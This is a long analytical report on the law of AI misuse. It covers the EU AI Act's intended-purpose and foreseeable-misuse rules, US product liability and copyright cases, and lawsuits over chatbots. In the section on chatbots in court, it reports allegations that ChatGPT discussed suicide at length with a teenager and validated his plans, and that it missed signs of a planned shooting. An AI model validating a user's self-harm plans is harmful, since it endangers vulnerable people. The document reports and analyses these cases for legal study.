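The purpose is also the use "as specified in the information supplied by the provider". An official therefore doesn't have to find out what anyone at the company privately intended. The information includes the instructions, the technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials, and statements", so a provider that advertises a use cannot easily disclaim it in the manual.

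Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use "not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. "May result" sets a low bar. The reference to other systems covers cases in which no person misbehaves, such as one company's AI agent sending another company's program the wrong kind of data. The definition doesn't require malice, but it does require a departure from the purpose that the provider stated.

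Under the Act, whether a system counts as "high-risk" depends largely on its intended purpose. High-risk systems include, for example, software that scores exams or sorts job applications. Providers of these systems have to assess the dangers of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. If a system's stated purpose keeps it out of the high-risk category, its provider doesn't have to make this assessment.

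The definition of misuse depends on a system's purpose, so it is hard to apply to a general-purpose system. Suppose a teacher pastes thirty exam essays into a chatbot and asks it to mark them. If the provider sells the chatbot for anything a person can put into words, marking essays is within its purpose. If the provider states no purpose beyond lawful use, as xAI's policy of January 2025 nearly did, misuse just means breaking the law or the terms. In neither case can an assessor tell from the label "misuse" how the harmful use relates to what the system does.

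### Broad systems in the Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on May 19, 2026. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even then the guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, says the rules that the guidelines interpret will start to apply on December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

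Under the draft, officials look at everything the provider has published about the system, including terms of service and advertising. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses are "deemed" part of its intended purpose. The European Commission adds that this applies particularly where the system's "functionalities and capabilities" make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The chatbot that marks essays would therefore count as high-risk, even if its provider had never mentioned schools.

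The Commission says a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by "merely asserting" in its terms of service that high-risk uses are excluded if its examples or product positioning promote those uses. For example, a company can't forbid exam marking in its terms and then run an advertisement that shows a teacher marking exams with the product. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the company's materials.

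The counter-argument is that a provider can still exclude a use just by saying so, as long as all its materials are consistent. For example, it could remove the teacher from the advertisement, repeat the exclusion in the manual and technical documentation, and leave the chatbot unchanged. The draft's general principles concern how the provider describes the system. They do not cover whether the system refuses to mark an exam or how many teachers use it for that.

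SpaceXSI's policy of August 2026 forbids "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect people's rights or well-being. Its examples are education, employment and credit, all areas on the Act's high-risk list. Under this wording, a teacher who reads over the chatbot's marks before entering them may not be making an automated decision. The policy would then not exclude that use, even though it closely resembles the exam scoring that the Act regulates. It is unclear whether the exclusion is concrete enough for the Commission.

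The objection is still largely right, although providers do face real constraints. A provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk category must stop selling the system for high-risk uses, and will lose some customers as a result. The Act also moves the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, which might apply to a school board that turns a general chatbot into its official examiner. Authorities also supervise the provider's classification of its own product. But while the Commission's draft stops a provider from excluding a use on paper and still selling the system for it, a provider can still exclude the use, stop selling the system for it, and do nothing to prevent it. Officials could address this by asking what the provider has done to enforce the exclusion.

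An opposite worry is that the rule covers too much. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes from the draft's examples that the Commission means to apply the high-risk rules broadly. If so, most providers of general chatbots have a strong reason to exclude every listed use, whether or not they expect customers to comply. This would lead to more exclusions that exist only on paper, which weaken the rule.

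Some high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, are legal and often useful, so the deeming rule doesn't settle what to do about undressing people in photographs. The EU has dealt with that separately. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists a new prohibition, effective December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content, such as "nudification" apps. In this summary, at least, the Commission identifies the systems by what they generate, not by the purpose their providers declare.

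### Starting from capabilities

European law already relies less on intended purpose when it regulates the models underneath such products. The European Parliament's research service says the AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

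The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet those duties. Under its safety chapter, providers identify the systemic risks a model could create, work out how each harm might come about, test the model, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must define risk levels in terms of what the model can do. A provider can't leave out a risk just because its terms prohibit the use. Signing is voluntary, and the European Parliament's researchers point out that following the Code does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that comes with an official European standard.

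According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires providers to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. These requirements make the provider answerable for managing risk, which the word "misuse" can obscure by focusing on the user.

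Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also starts from capabilities, despite its title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST first issued it in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. Under the guidance, developers should describe who might want to cause which harm with a model, and estimate the relevant capabilities before they build it, for instance by looking at similar existing models. They should then measure those capabilities and make sure they can manage the risk before release. In 2024, the developer of an image editor following this guidance would have looked at the clothes-removal apps already on the market and asked whether the new model could do the same.

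Both approaches depend on which capabilities the assessor thinks of testing. Every signatory to the Code must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fake intimate images are not on the list, so a provider assesses them only if it identifies them as a further systemic risk. NIST named a wider range of risks when it announced its draft, including non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material as well as biological weapons.

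xAI's own framework includes a method that would have worked for likenesses. For biological and chemical weapons, the company breaks the making of a weapon into stages, looks for the steps that hold people up, and blocks its models from helping with those. The list runs from planning and getting round supply controls to laboratory methods. Making a fake nude has far fewer steps. The user finds a photograph, uploads it, types a sentence and saves the result. The one step that used to hold people up was the skilled retouching, and the model does that. An assessor who had drawn up this list would have seen that the remaining places to intervene were the upload, the instruction and the output, all of which the company controlled.

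### Foresight on paper

Such documents are strong evidence of what a maker foresaw, mainly because they carry dates. xAI could not plausibly have claimed in 2026 that it had never thought of pornographic likenesses, because it had banned them a year earlier. OpenAI's card shows in much more detail what the company foresaw, and also shows that it acted on that foresight.

This creates an awkward incentive, because the more thoroughly a company documents what could go wrong, the more it can be shown to have known. A cautious lawyer might advise it to write less. An assessor should therefore not treat the omission of a harm from a safety framework as a sign of innocence. The company may have overlooked the harm, judged it too small, or studied it and kept the results private, and the published text seldom reveals which. An outsider can still check whether the harm was predictable from the capability.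 With Grok, the launch announcement and the use policy were enough to establish that.

Kerry Smith, who heads the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, told reporters in January 2026 that companies must test products before sale to make sure they lack "the capability to generate this material". Such tests can establish what a product can do and how hard it is to make it do so, but not what share of customers' use would be of this kind. OpenAI's 98.4% is a proportion of the unsafe videos that testers tried to produce, so it would be the same whether one customer in a million or one in ten asked for such a video.

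## Product liability for foreseeable misuse

Companies sort a product's uses largely by themselves before release, but after an injury a court may have to sort them again, with lawyers for the injured person and the company arguing against each other. In the United States this happens mostly in product liability, the branch of law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries their products cause. American judges have been deciding for some sixty years how far it protects people hurt when someone misuses a product.

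### From intended use to foreseeable use

In 1955, William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a power tool that could serve as a saw, drill or lathe. In 1957 he was using it as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. Expert witnesses blamed screws that were too weak to hold the machine's parts together against normal vibration. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963), the Supreme Court of California upheld the jury's award of $65,000. Justice Roger Traynor's opinion set out a rule of strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. Greenman needed to show only that a defect he didn't know about had injured him while he used the tool "in a way it was intended to be used".

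Misuse was not at issue, since Greenman was using the lathe for its normal purpose. But taken literally, "intended" would free a manufacturer from liability whenever a customer departed from the manual. That reading is hard to reconcile with another part of the opinion, where Traynor approved of courts' refusal to let manufacturers "define the scope" of their own responsibility.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published a similar rule in 1965 as section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. A Restatement summarises judge-made law and binds nobody until a court adopts it, as courts in most states did with this section. Section 402A makes sellers liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. The official comments give two examples of injuries it doesn't cover. A person who knocks a bottled drink against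 a radiator to get the cap off can't recover for the injury, because that is abnormal handling. A person who gets drunk on whiskey can't recover either, because good whiskey makes people drunk and buyers know it. The first injury comes from misuse and the second from the nature of the product. Courts have since become much more generous to people who misuse products, as in the first example, but have hardly changed their position on cases like the second.

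New York's highest court made the first of these changes in *Micallef v. Miehle* (1976). Paul Micallef, who ran a printing press, saw a speck on the plate and tried to wipe it off while the press was running. Printers commonly did this because stopping the machine would have caused hours of delay. The rollers caught his hand. The court ordered a new trial and held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to protect people during an "unintended yet reasonably foreseeable use" as well as an intended one.

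Section 2 of the Institute's Restatement (Third), published in 1998, makes foreseeability part of the test for defective design. A design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff therefore has to point to something the manufacturer could have built instead, such as a guard over the rollers of Micallef's press.

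Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of the accident multiplied by the loss *L*, or *B* < *P* × *L*. If a guard costs $300 and removes a 1-in-500 chance, over the life of the press, of an injury worth $400,000, the expected loss without it is $800, so the manufacturer should have fitted it. If printers hardly ever reached into a running press and the chance was 1 in 5,000, the expected loss would be $80 and the guard would cost more than it saved. *P* includes accidents caused by foreseeable misuse, whoever is at fault for the misuse. Courts also consider things that are harder to value in dollars, such as how much the guard slows the work.

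The comments to section 2 don't require manufacturers to design against every conceivable abuse. In one example, a student climbs the back of a wooden chair to reach a high shelf and falls when the top bar breaks. The manufacturer doesn't have to make the chair strong enough for that use. Less extreme misuse may still reduce the damages or show that something other than a defect caused the injury, and states treat such misuse differently.

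### Misuse of manner and misuse of purpose

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of product misuse. Misuse of manner is using a product for its proper purpose but badly, as a speeding driver does. Misuse of purpose is using it for something else, as the student did when using the chair as a ladder.

A manufacturer can usually predict misuse of manner more easily, because it knows what its customers are trying to do. The Golfing Gizmo was a ball on an elastic cord for practising golf at home, and its packaging read "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player." In July 1967 a teenager named Fred Hauter set one up in his front yard according to the printed instructions, hit the ball badly, and was seriously injured when it came back and hit him. The Supreme Court of California upheld a judgment for the family in *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975). The sellers had marketed the Gizmo to unskilled golfers, who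 mis-hit the ball, so a bad swing was part of its ordinary use.

A manufacturer can foresee a misuse and still not be liable for it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a young factory worker hurt his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in the safety gate. The manufacturer knew that the employer did this, but New York's highest court ruled in its favour because it had sold the machine with a working gate and did not have to design safety features that nobody could get around. The developer of an AI system might compare a user who defeats its filters to the employer who cut the gate. The comparison fails if an ordinary request gets past the filters, because the user has not tampered with a safeguard.

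When the user's purpose is criminal, plaintiffs have usually lost. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the public agency that owned the buildings sued three companies whose fertiliser products had allegedly gone into the bomb, arguing that the companies could have made those products harder to turn into explosives. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the suit in *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp* (1999). The judges did not think the manufacturers could reasonably have foreseen the bombing, and treated the bombers' acts as the legal cause of the damage.

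Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing had lost a similar case the year before. The federal appeals court in that case thought that so few people could manage the complicated process of making such a bomb that the manufacturer didn't have to expect it. Under this reasoning, how easy a harmful use is helps show whether it was foreseeable. That helped the fertiliser company, but it would count against the maker of an image tool that can turn a photograph of someone into a nude image in response to a single typed sentence.

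### Bullets that worked as designed

On December 7, 1993, a man shot passengers on a Long Island Railroad commuter train, killing six and wounding nineteen. He had loaded his handgun with Winchester "Black Talon" bullets, which their manufacturer, Olin, designed to expand on impact and cause worse wounds than ordinary bullets. Olin had developed them for the police but also sold them to the public until November 1993, when it stopped after an outcry. The gunman had allegedly bought his before then. Carolyn McCarthy, whose husband was killed, and two of the wounded sued Olin for defective design and negligent marketing. In *McCarthy v. Olin Corporation* (1997), the Second Circuit ended the suit by a vote of two to one, before any court had heard evidence.

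The majority rejected the design claim because New York law required the plaintiffs to show that the bullet was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use. That use was to kill or wound severely, and the plaintiffs conceded that the bullet had performed as Olin intended. The judges quoted a New York court's ruling on the same shooting, which said that a defect "is related to its condition, not its intrinsic function". They also refused to weigh the bullet's dangers against its usefulness. The judges thought the purpose of that comparison was to determine whether a manufacturer could have made the product safer, and they saw no point in looking for a safer version of something whose "sole utility is to kill and maim".

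On the marketing claim, the majority accepted that Olin might have foreseen criminal use. But in New York, being able to foresee a harm does not by itself create a legal duty to prevent it, and Olin had no control over the gunman. The judges feared that a duty to guard against criminals would expose manufacturers to "limitless liability" and drive lawful ammunition off the market.

A person injured when a faulty bullet exploded in their gun would have had a good claim, but the people wounded by bullets that worked properly had none. So the closer a harm is to what a product does, the harder it is to call the product defective. The manufacturer won because the majority clearly found that severe wounding was what this report calls a core affordance of the bullet. A ruling of "no defect" is therefore not evidence that a harmful use was an edge case.

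Judge Guido Calabresi dissented, mainly because he wanted to send the questions to New York's highest court, which had not yet answered them. He also argued that the plaintiffs might well have a case, because a seller can be negligent in choosing its customers even if the product is lawful and well made. He wrote that a company can properly sell tanks to the army but presumably not to the general public. Olin had sold the bullets to civilians in a black box decorated with a bird of prey's claws. He added that a crime does not excuse earlier conduct that was wrong because it risked that crime.

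Calabresi thought that even the design claim might succeed, because Olin had an alternative: a bullet without the feature that made the wounds worse. The majority saw no alternative because it described the same bullet differently.

### Liability for whole categories

A 1995 draft of the third Restatement, which the dissent quotes at length, addresses this difficulty. It says that courts don't condemn products such as alcohol, tobacco, firearms and above-ground swimming pools merely because some people think nobody should sell them. The plaintiff has to propose a better design for the product.

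The draft Restatement added a cautious exception. Several courts had suggested that some designs are "so manifestly unreasonable", with so little social value and so much danger, that a plaintiff need not show a safer alternative. The draft's example was a toy gun that fires hard rubber pellets fast enough to injure a child. A gun that shoots ping-pong balls is an obvious alternative if the product is defined simply as a toy gun. But if it is defined as a toy gun that can hurt people, no harmless version is possible, because the buyer wants the same ability to hurt that the injured child complains of. A court that accepted the second definition could still find the design defective under the exception. The final Restatement kept both the rule and the exception in its comments.

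This is the same problem as deciding whether a clothes-removal tool is a photo editor. The plaintiffs could argue that the ordinary bullet was an alternative if the Black Talon was described simply as ammunition, or that the exception might apply if it was described as ammunition that wounds more severely. The majority chose the narrower description, which ruled out the alternative, and then refused to weigh the bullet's danger against its usefulness, which ruled out the exception. Even with that weighing, it is doubtful that the exception would have applied, because the police had a use for the bullets.

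The exception also can't protect people whom the buyer means to harm, because it depends on what the buyer would choose. It covers designs so dangerous and useless that "no rational adult, fully aware of the relevant facts" would choose them. That works for the toy gun, because parents don't want their children hurt. But a man who wants to humiliate a colleague has a reason to choose a clothes-removal app.

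Two state courts went further than the drafters. Maryland's highest court held in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985) that the makers and sellers of cheap, short-barrelled handguns were liable to people whom criminals shot with them. The court reasoned that such guns were too inaccurate and badly made to be much good for sport or defence, and that the industry knew they were mainly used in crime. It relied on what this report calls share of use, together with design and promotion. A year later, in an asbestos case, Louisiana's supreme court held that a product could be "unreasonably dangerous per se" if its danger outweighed its usefulness. Legislators overturned both decisions in 1988.

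Calabresi gave the best argument for allowing such claims, which is that making a manufacturer pay for injuries doesn't ban its product. The product stays on sale at a higher price if buyers value it enough to cover the cost of the injuries, and if they don't, it was doing more harm than good. The law professor Carl Bogus also asked how the law could impose liability for an unreasonably dangerous feature but not for an unreasonably dangerous product.

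The opposing argument is mostly that legislators, rather than juries, should decide. A jury hears about one death but has to judge a product with millions of users. Legislators can hear from all those users and make exceptions for the police or farmers. This is a sound reason for caution about imposing liability for products with many harmless uses, but a much weaker one for something like the pellet gun or a product that hardly anyone buys except to do harm.

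In 2005, Congress barred most civil suits over the criminal misuse of guns. The statute still allows design-defect claims when someone has used a gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. But it treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the sole legal cause of the injury, so the claim fails even if the crime was foreseeable. Claims that a gun works badly can still go forward. The Second Circuit, which had ruled for Olin, has since revived a design-defect suit by Michael and Julia Colwell over the P320 pistol, with one judge dissenting.

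### Chatbots in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. They allege that he first used the chatbot for homework, and that it later discussed suicide with him at length and validated his plans. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI's own monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages. The family attributes his death to "deliberate design choices" and denies that it was an "unforeseen edge case".

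OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied the chatbot caused the death and argued that, to the extent anything did, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer found this defence hard to believe in *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The company also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and to people he trusted more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used the chatbot exactly as OpenAI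 had programmed it to act.

Defence lawyers routinely list every argument they might want later, so the string of adjectives probably isn't OpenAI's considered theory of the case. But the adjectives require different evidence. OpenAI can use its own documents to show that a use was unauthorised, if its terms forbid it, and unintended, if the company had other purposes in mind. Whether the use was unforeseeable depends on what a reasonable company would have expected. The same documents count against OpenAI on that question, because a company has to think of a use before banning it, and wouldn't monitor conversations for signs of it without expecting it to happen.

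The referrals to crisis resources are better evidence for the defence, because they show that a safeguard was operating. The dispute is then over whether a stronger safeguard, such as ending the conversation or alerting someone who could help, was a reasonable alternative design. If the family's account is right, the harm also came from the same behaviour as the benefit. A chatbot that remembers what a person says and responds warmly is pleasant company for most people, but it might respond the same way to someone whose plans it should discourage.

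A federal judge had already considered some of these issues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide in 2024 after long exchanges with chatbots that played fictional characters. Garcia alleges that the app's design contributed to his death. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the company's argument that strict liability did not apply because a chatbot is software, not a tangible good. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, including the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

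Conway also found that the complaint adequately alleged a duty of care. In Florida, people who create a foreseeable risk of harm have a duty to reduce it if they are in a position to control it. New York's rule in the Black Talon case was nearly the reverse, so the same foresight can support a claim in one state but not in another. The products also differ in a way that ought to matter in any state. Olin had no contact with a bullet after selling it, whereas Character Technologies ran every conversation on its own service and could have changed the design between messages.

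Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by lawyers for the family, called the decision "truly historic". The company had argued that the Constitution protects chatbot output as speech, and Judge Conway was "not prepared" to accept that at such an early stage. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she analysed the issue only cursorily. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories of this kind might offer plaintiffs "false hope". The ruling is narrower than the family's lawyers suggest. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. The parties settled in January 2026, so no one will prove either point in that case.

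Lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University concern violence against other people. On April 17, 2025, a student killed two people there and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of those killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* quotes her statement that the company "knew this would happen". The complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was about to hurt people. It alleges that either ChatGPT failed to make that connection or OpenAI never designed it to, and that ChatGPT should have flagged the conversations for human review.

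OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has asked the court to dismiss the cases. In one motion, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In another, covering three suits, it argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that OpenAI isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defence, which Joshi disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

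The argument about factual information is strong for any single answer, because hunters, novelists and worried parents ask about guns too, and a company can't refuse the one dangerous person without refusing them. Joshi's proposed alternative, a system that looks for a pattern across months of conversation, avoids that problem because it could leave each answer available. Its weakness is false alarms. If one user in a million is planning an attack, and a detector catches nearly all such users while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the rest, it would flag about a thousand harmless people for every dangerous one. Human reviewers might cope with that number, but the police could not visit them all, and every flag would mean a stranger reading someone's private conversation. Whether this is a reasonable alternative design depends on the real error rates, which a court can learn only if the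 case reaches the evidence stage.

Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation and filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Rinkerman, 2026). In September 2026 a federal judge sent the civil suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling decided which court should hear the state's consumer-protection claims, not whether ChatGPT is defective.

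### The revised European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

Under the new directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", along with its design, its instructions, and any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, which guide interpretation, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A manufacturer can't escape liability by contract, including through its terms of service. Its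 liability also can't be reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage, if a defect also contributed.

Injured people will also find it easier to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If a product is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect was likely.

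These rules would probably help a family like the Raines, because a court could take their son's age and state of mind into account. They may do less for victims of deliberate wrongdoing. Both examples in the recitals involve carelessness or immaturity, and a court could reasonably hold that harassment is unreasonable misuse. The directive compensates harm to mental health only if it is medically recognised, so much humiliation would not qualify. The recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product, so European lawyers can expect their own version of the argument about whether a chatbot's answer is part of the software or information the software produces.

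Some American courts require an alternative design. A European court instead asks what safety people are entitled to expect, so it can in principle find a product defective even if nobody has proposed a better design. Claimants in Europe could use this test to avoid the reasoning in the Black Talon case, but judges may well decide that nobody is entitled to expect a product to be free of a danger essential to its function, such as the sharpness of a knife.

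### Settlements and hindsight

Few lawsuits get far enough to establish what happened, because most American civil cases settle or end on a lawyer's motion. When a judge dismisses a case early, as in the Black Talon litigation, the public learns a rule of law but nothing about how the company made its decisions. The public may not learn even the rule if the parties settle, as in Garcia's case. In a case that goes on longer, each side has to hand over internal documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath, which can reveal information that outsiders could hardly get otherwise, such as a company's rejected designs.

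Jurors also judge foreseeability when they already know what happened. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), people considered whether a city should have paid for precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who decided beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those who knew that the flood had occurred saw the same evidence but called the decision not to take precautions negligent. A verdict that a misuse was foreseeable may therefore partly reflect the knowledge that it happened. Documents from before the injury are a useful check, as is the number of similar warnings the company received about things that never happened.

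The cases that reach court are also unrepresentative. A plaintiff needs an identifiable company to sue and an injury serious enough for the damages to cover years of legal work. Deaths meet those conditions far more often than embarrassment does, so the law reports can contain almost nothing about minor harms that a product easily does to a great many people.

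## Laws on tools made for wrongdoing

The maker of the Black Talon bullet won in court partly because severe wounding was the bullet's purpose. Under some other laws, a finding that a product has a harmful purpose counts against the seller. In the United States, for example, a shop that sells a microphone disguised as a fountain pen commits a crime, even if the microphone works perfectly. Under such laws, a judge or jury has to decide whether a tool is for wrongdoing, which is close to deciding whether a harmful use is core. The laws differ in which facts decide that question.

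### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

A film studio would rather sue one company for copyright infringement than a million of that company's customers. American judges allow this under a doctrine called contributory infringement. They had to develop it because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, Congress never wrote a standard for it into the Copyright Act.

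In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two studios sued over the Betamax, a home video recorder. Most owners used it to record a programme and watch it later, which the Supreme Court considered lawful, but some built up libraries of films. The Court borrowed a rule from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary goods with real lawful uses, even if some buyers infringe. Sony won by five votes to four because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Read literally, the word "capable" excuses a seller whose customers mostly infringe, as long as a substantial lawful use is possible. Justice Harry Blackmun, who dissented, would have held a seller liable if virtually all use of the product was infringing.

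*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. A statistician working for the film and music companies estimated that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. The distributors replied that the rest amounted to a substantial lawful use. All nine justices ruled against the distributors but disagreed about the lawful use. Three thought the evidence for it was too thin, and three thought it was about as good as Sony's had been.

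The distributors lost because they had taken "active steps" to encourage infringement, for instance by marketing the software to users of Napster, an earlier music-sharing service that had itself lost in court. The justices also noted that the distributors' advertising income grew with traffic and that they had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, though failing to filter would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

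Cox Communications, an internet provider with millions of customers, did not promote copyright infringement. But a monitoring company sent it more than 160,000 notices linking subscribers to suspected infringement, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts. Music companies argued that this was inadequate, and a jury awarded them $1 billion.

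On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that contributory infringement requires intent. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or offered a service tailored to it. A service is tailored to infringement if it fails the *Sony* test because it has no substantial lawful use. Serving a particular customer who the provider knows will infringe is not enough. Appeals courts had used a looser standard, "knowledge plus material contribution", for over fifty years. The majority seems to have rejected that standard, according to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026).

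Under this rule, a provider that never encouraged infringement can ignore any number of accurate complaints without being liable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, raised this problem in a separate opinion. She agreed that Cox should win because it had not intended to help infringers, but thought the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability" (Axios, *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026). In 1998, Congress had offered internet companies protection from copyright suits if, among other things, they had a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. Sotomayor argued that providers who face no realistic threat of a suit have little reason to keep such a policy. The majority replied that the 1998 statute only gives providers a defence and doesn't make anyone liable.

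Sotomayor would have left open liability for aiding and abetting. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* traces her reasoning to two recent cases, in which the Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack and gun makers liable for violence by Mexican cartels. Her approach would therefore also excuse most companies that merely keep serving everyone, but it could still make a company liable if it knowingly gave an infringer special help. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, think the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning" of intent, though they warn critics not to overlook the larger picture.

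The result is easier to defend for internet access than for most other services. Cox's strongest sanction was disconnection, which also cuts off email for everyone in the house, so it could do little to stop misuse without also stopping legitimate use. A company that runs an image generator can refuse one request and carry out the next, so it has much less excuse for ignoring abuse. The majority's rule doesn't account for that difference.

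The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to win suits against companies, including AI companies, over users who infringe with their tools. That applies to companies that do not themselves infringe. *Cox* leaves open whether a company infringes directly when its own servers produce a copied picture.

### "Primarily useful" and "primarily designed"

In 1968, Congress made it a crime to make, sell or possess a device if the person knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The Senate committee's examples included microphones hidden in a cuff link and a martini olive. The committee added that a device is not illegal merely because it is small or because someone could adapt it for wiretapping. An ordinary voice recorder is therefore legal, even though someone could hide it to record a spouse. But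 it is a crime to advertise any device, even an ordinary one, for secret interception. The law exempts telephone companies, government agencies and their suppliers, but not independent researchers.

Prosecutors used this law against Hammad Akbar, who sold StealthGenie, an app that secretly copied calls and messages from the phone it was on. He pleaded guilty in 2014 and was fined $500,000. Buyers needed physical access to the phone only to install the app, and the company predicted in its business plan that most sales would come from people who suspected their partners of cheating. This was an easy case because the app's design, marketing and expected use all supported the charge.

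The anti-circumvention rules of 1998 cover tools for breaking the digital locks on films, games and other copyrighted works. A tool is illegal if it is "primarily designed" to break such locks, if it has only limited commercially significant uses besides breaking them, or if the seller markets it for that purpose. A seller whose design documents show an innocent purpose can therefore still lose if customers buy the tool mainly to break locks.

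Congress also applied the ban to any "part" of a product. 321 Studios sold software that copied DVDs and argued that its customers were making lawful backups. In 2004, a federal judge in California ruled against the company because part of the software did nothing except defeat the disc's lock. Under *Sony*, the backups would have been a strong defence, but the court judged that part by itself. An assessor should likewise judge an undressing function separately from photo editing.

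Researchers get narrow exemptions for studying encryption and for testing the security of a system with its owner's permission. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also permit other kinds of digital lock-breaking, but not the sale of tools for it. Researchers who are allowed to break a lock may therefore have to make their own tools.

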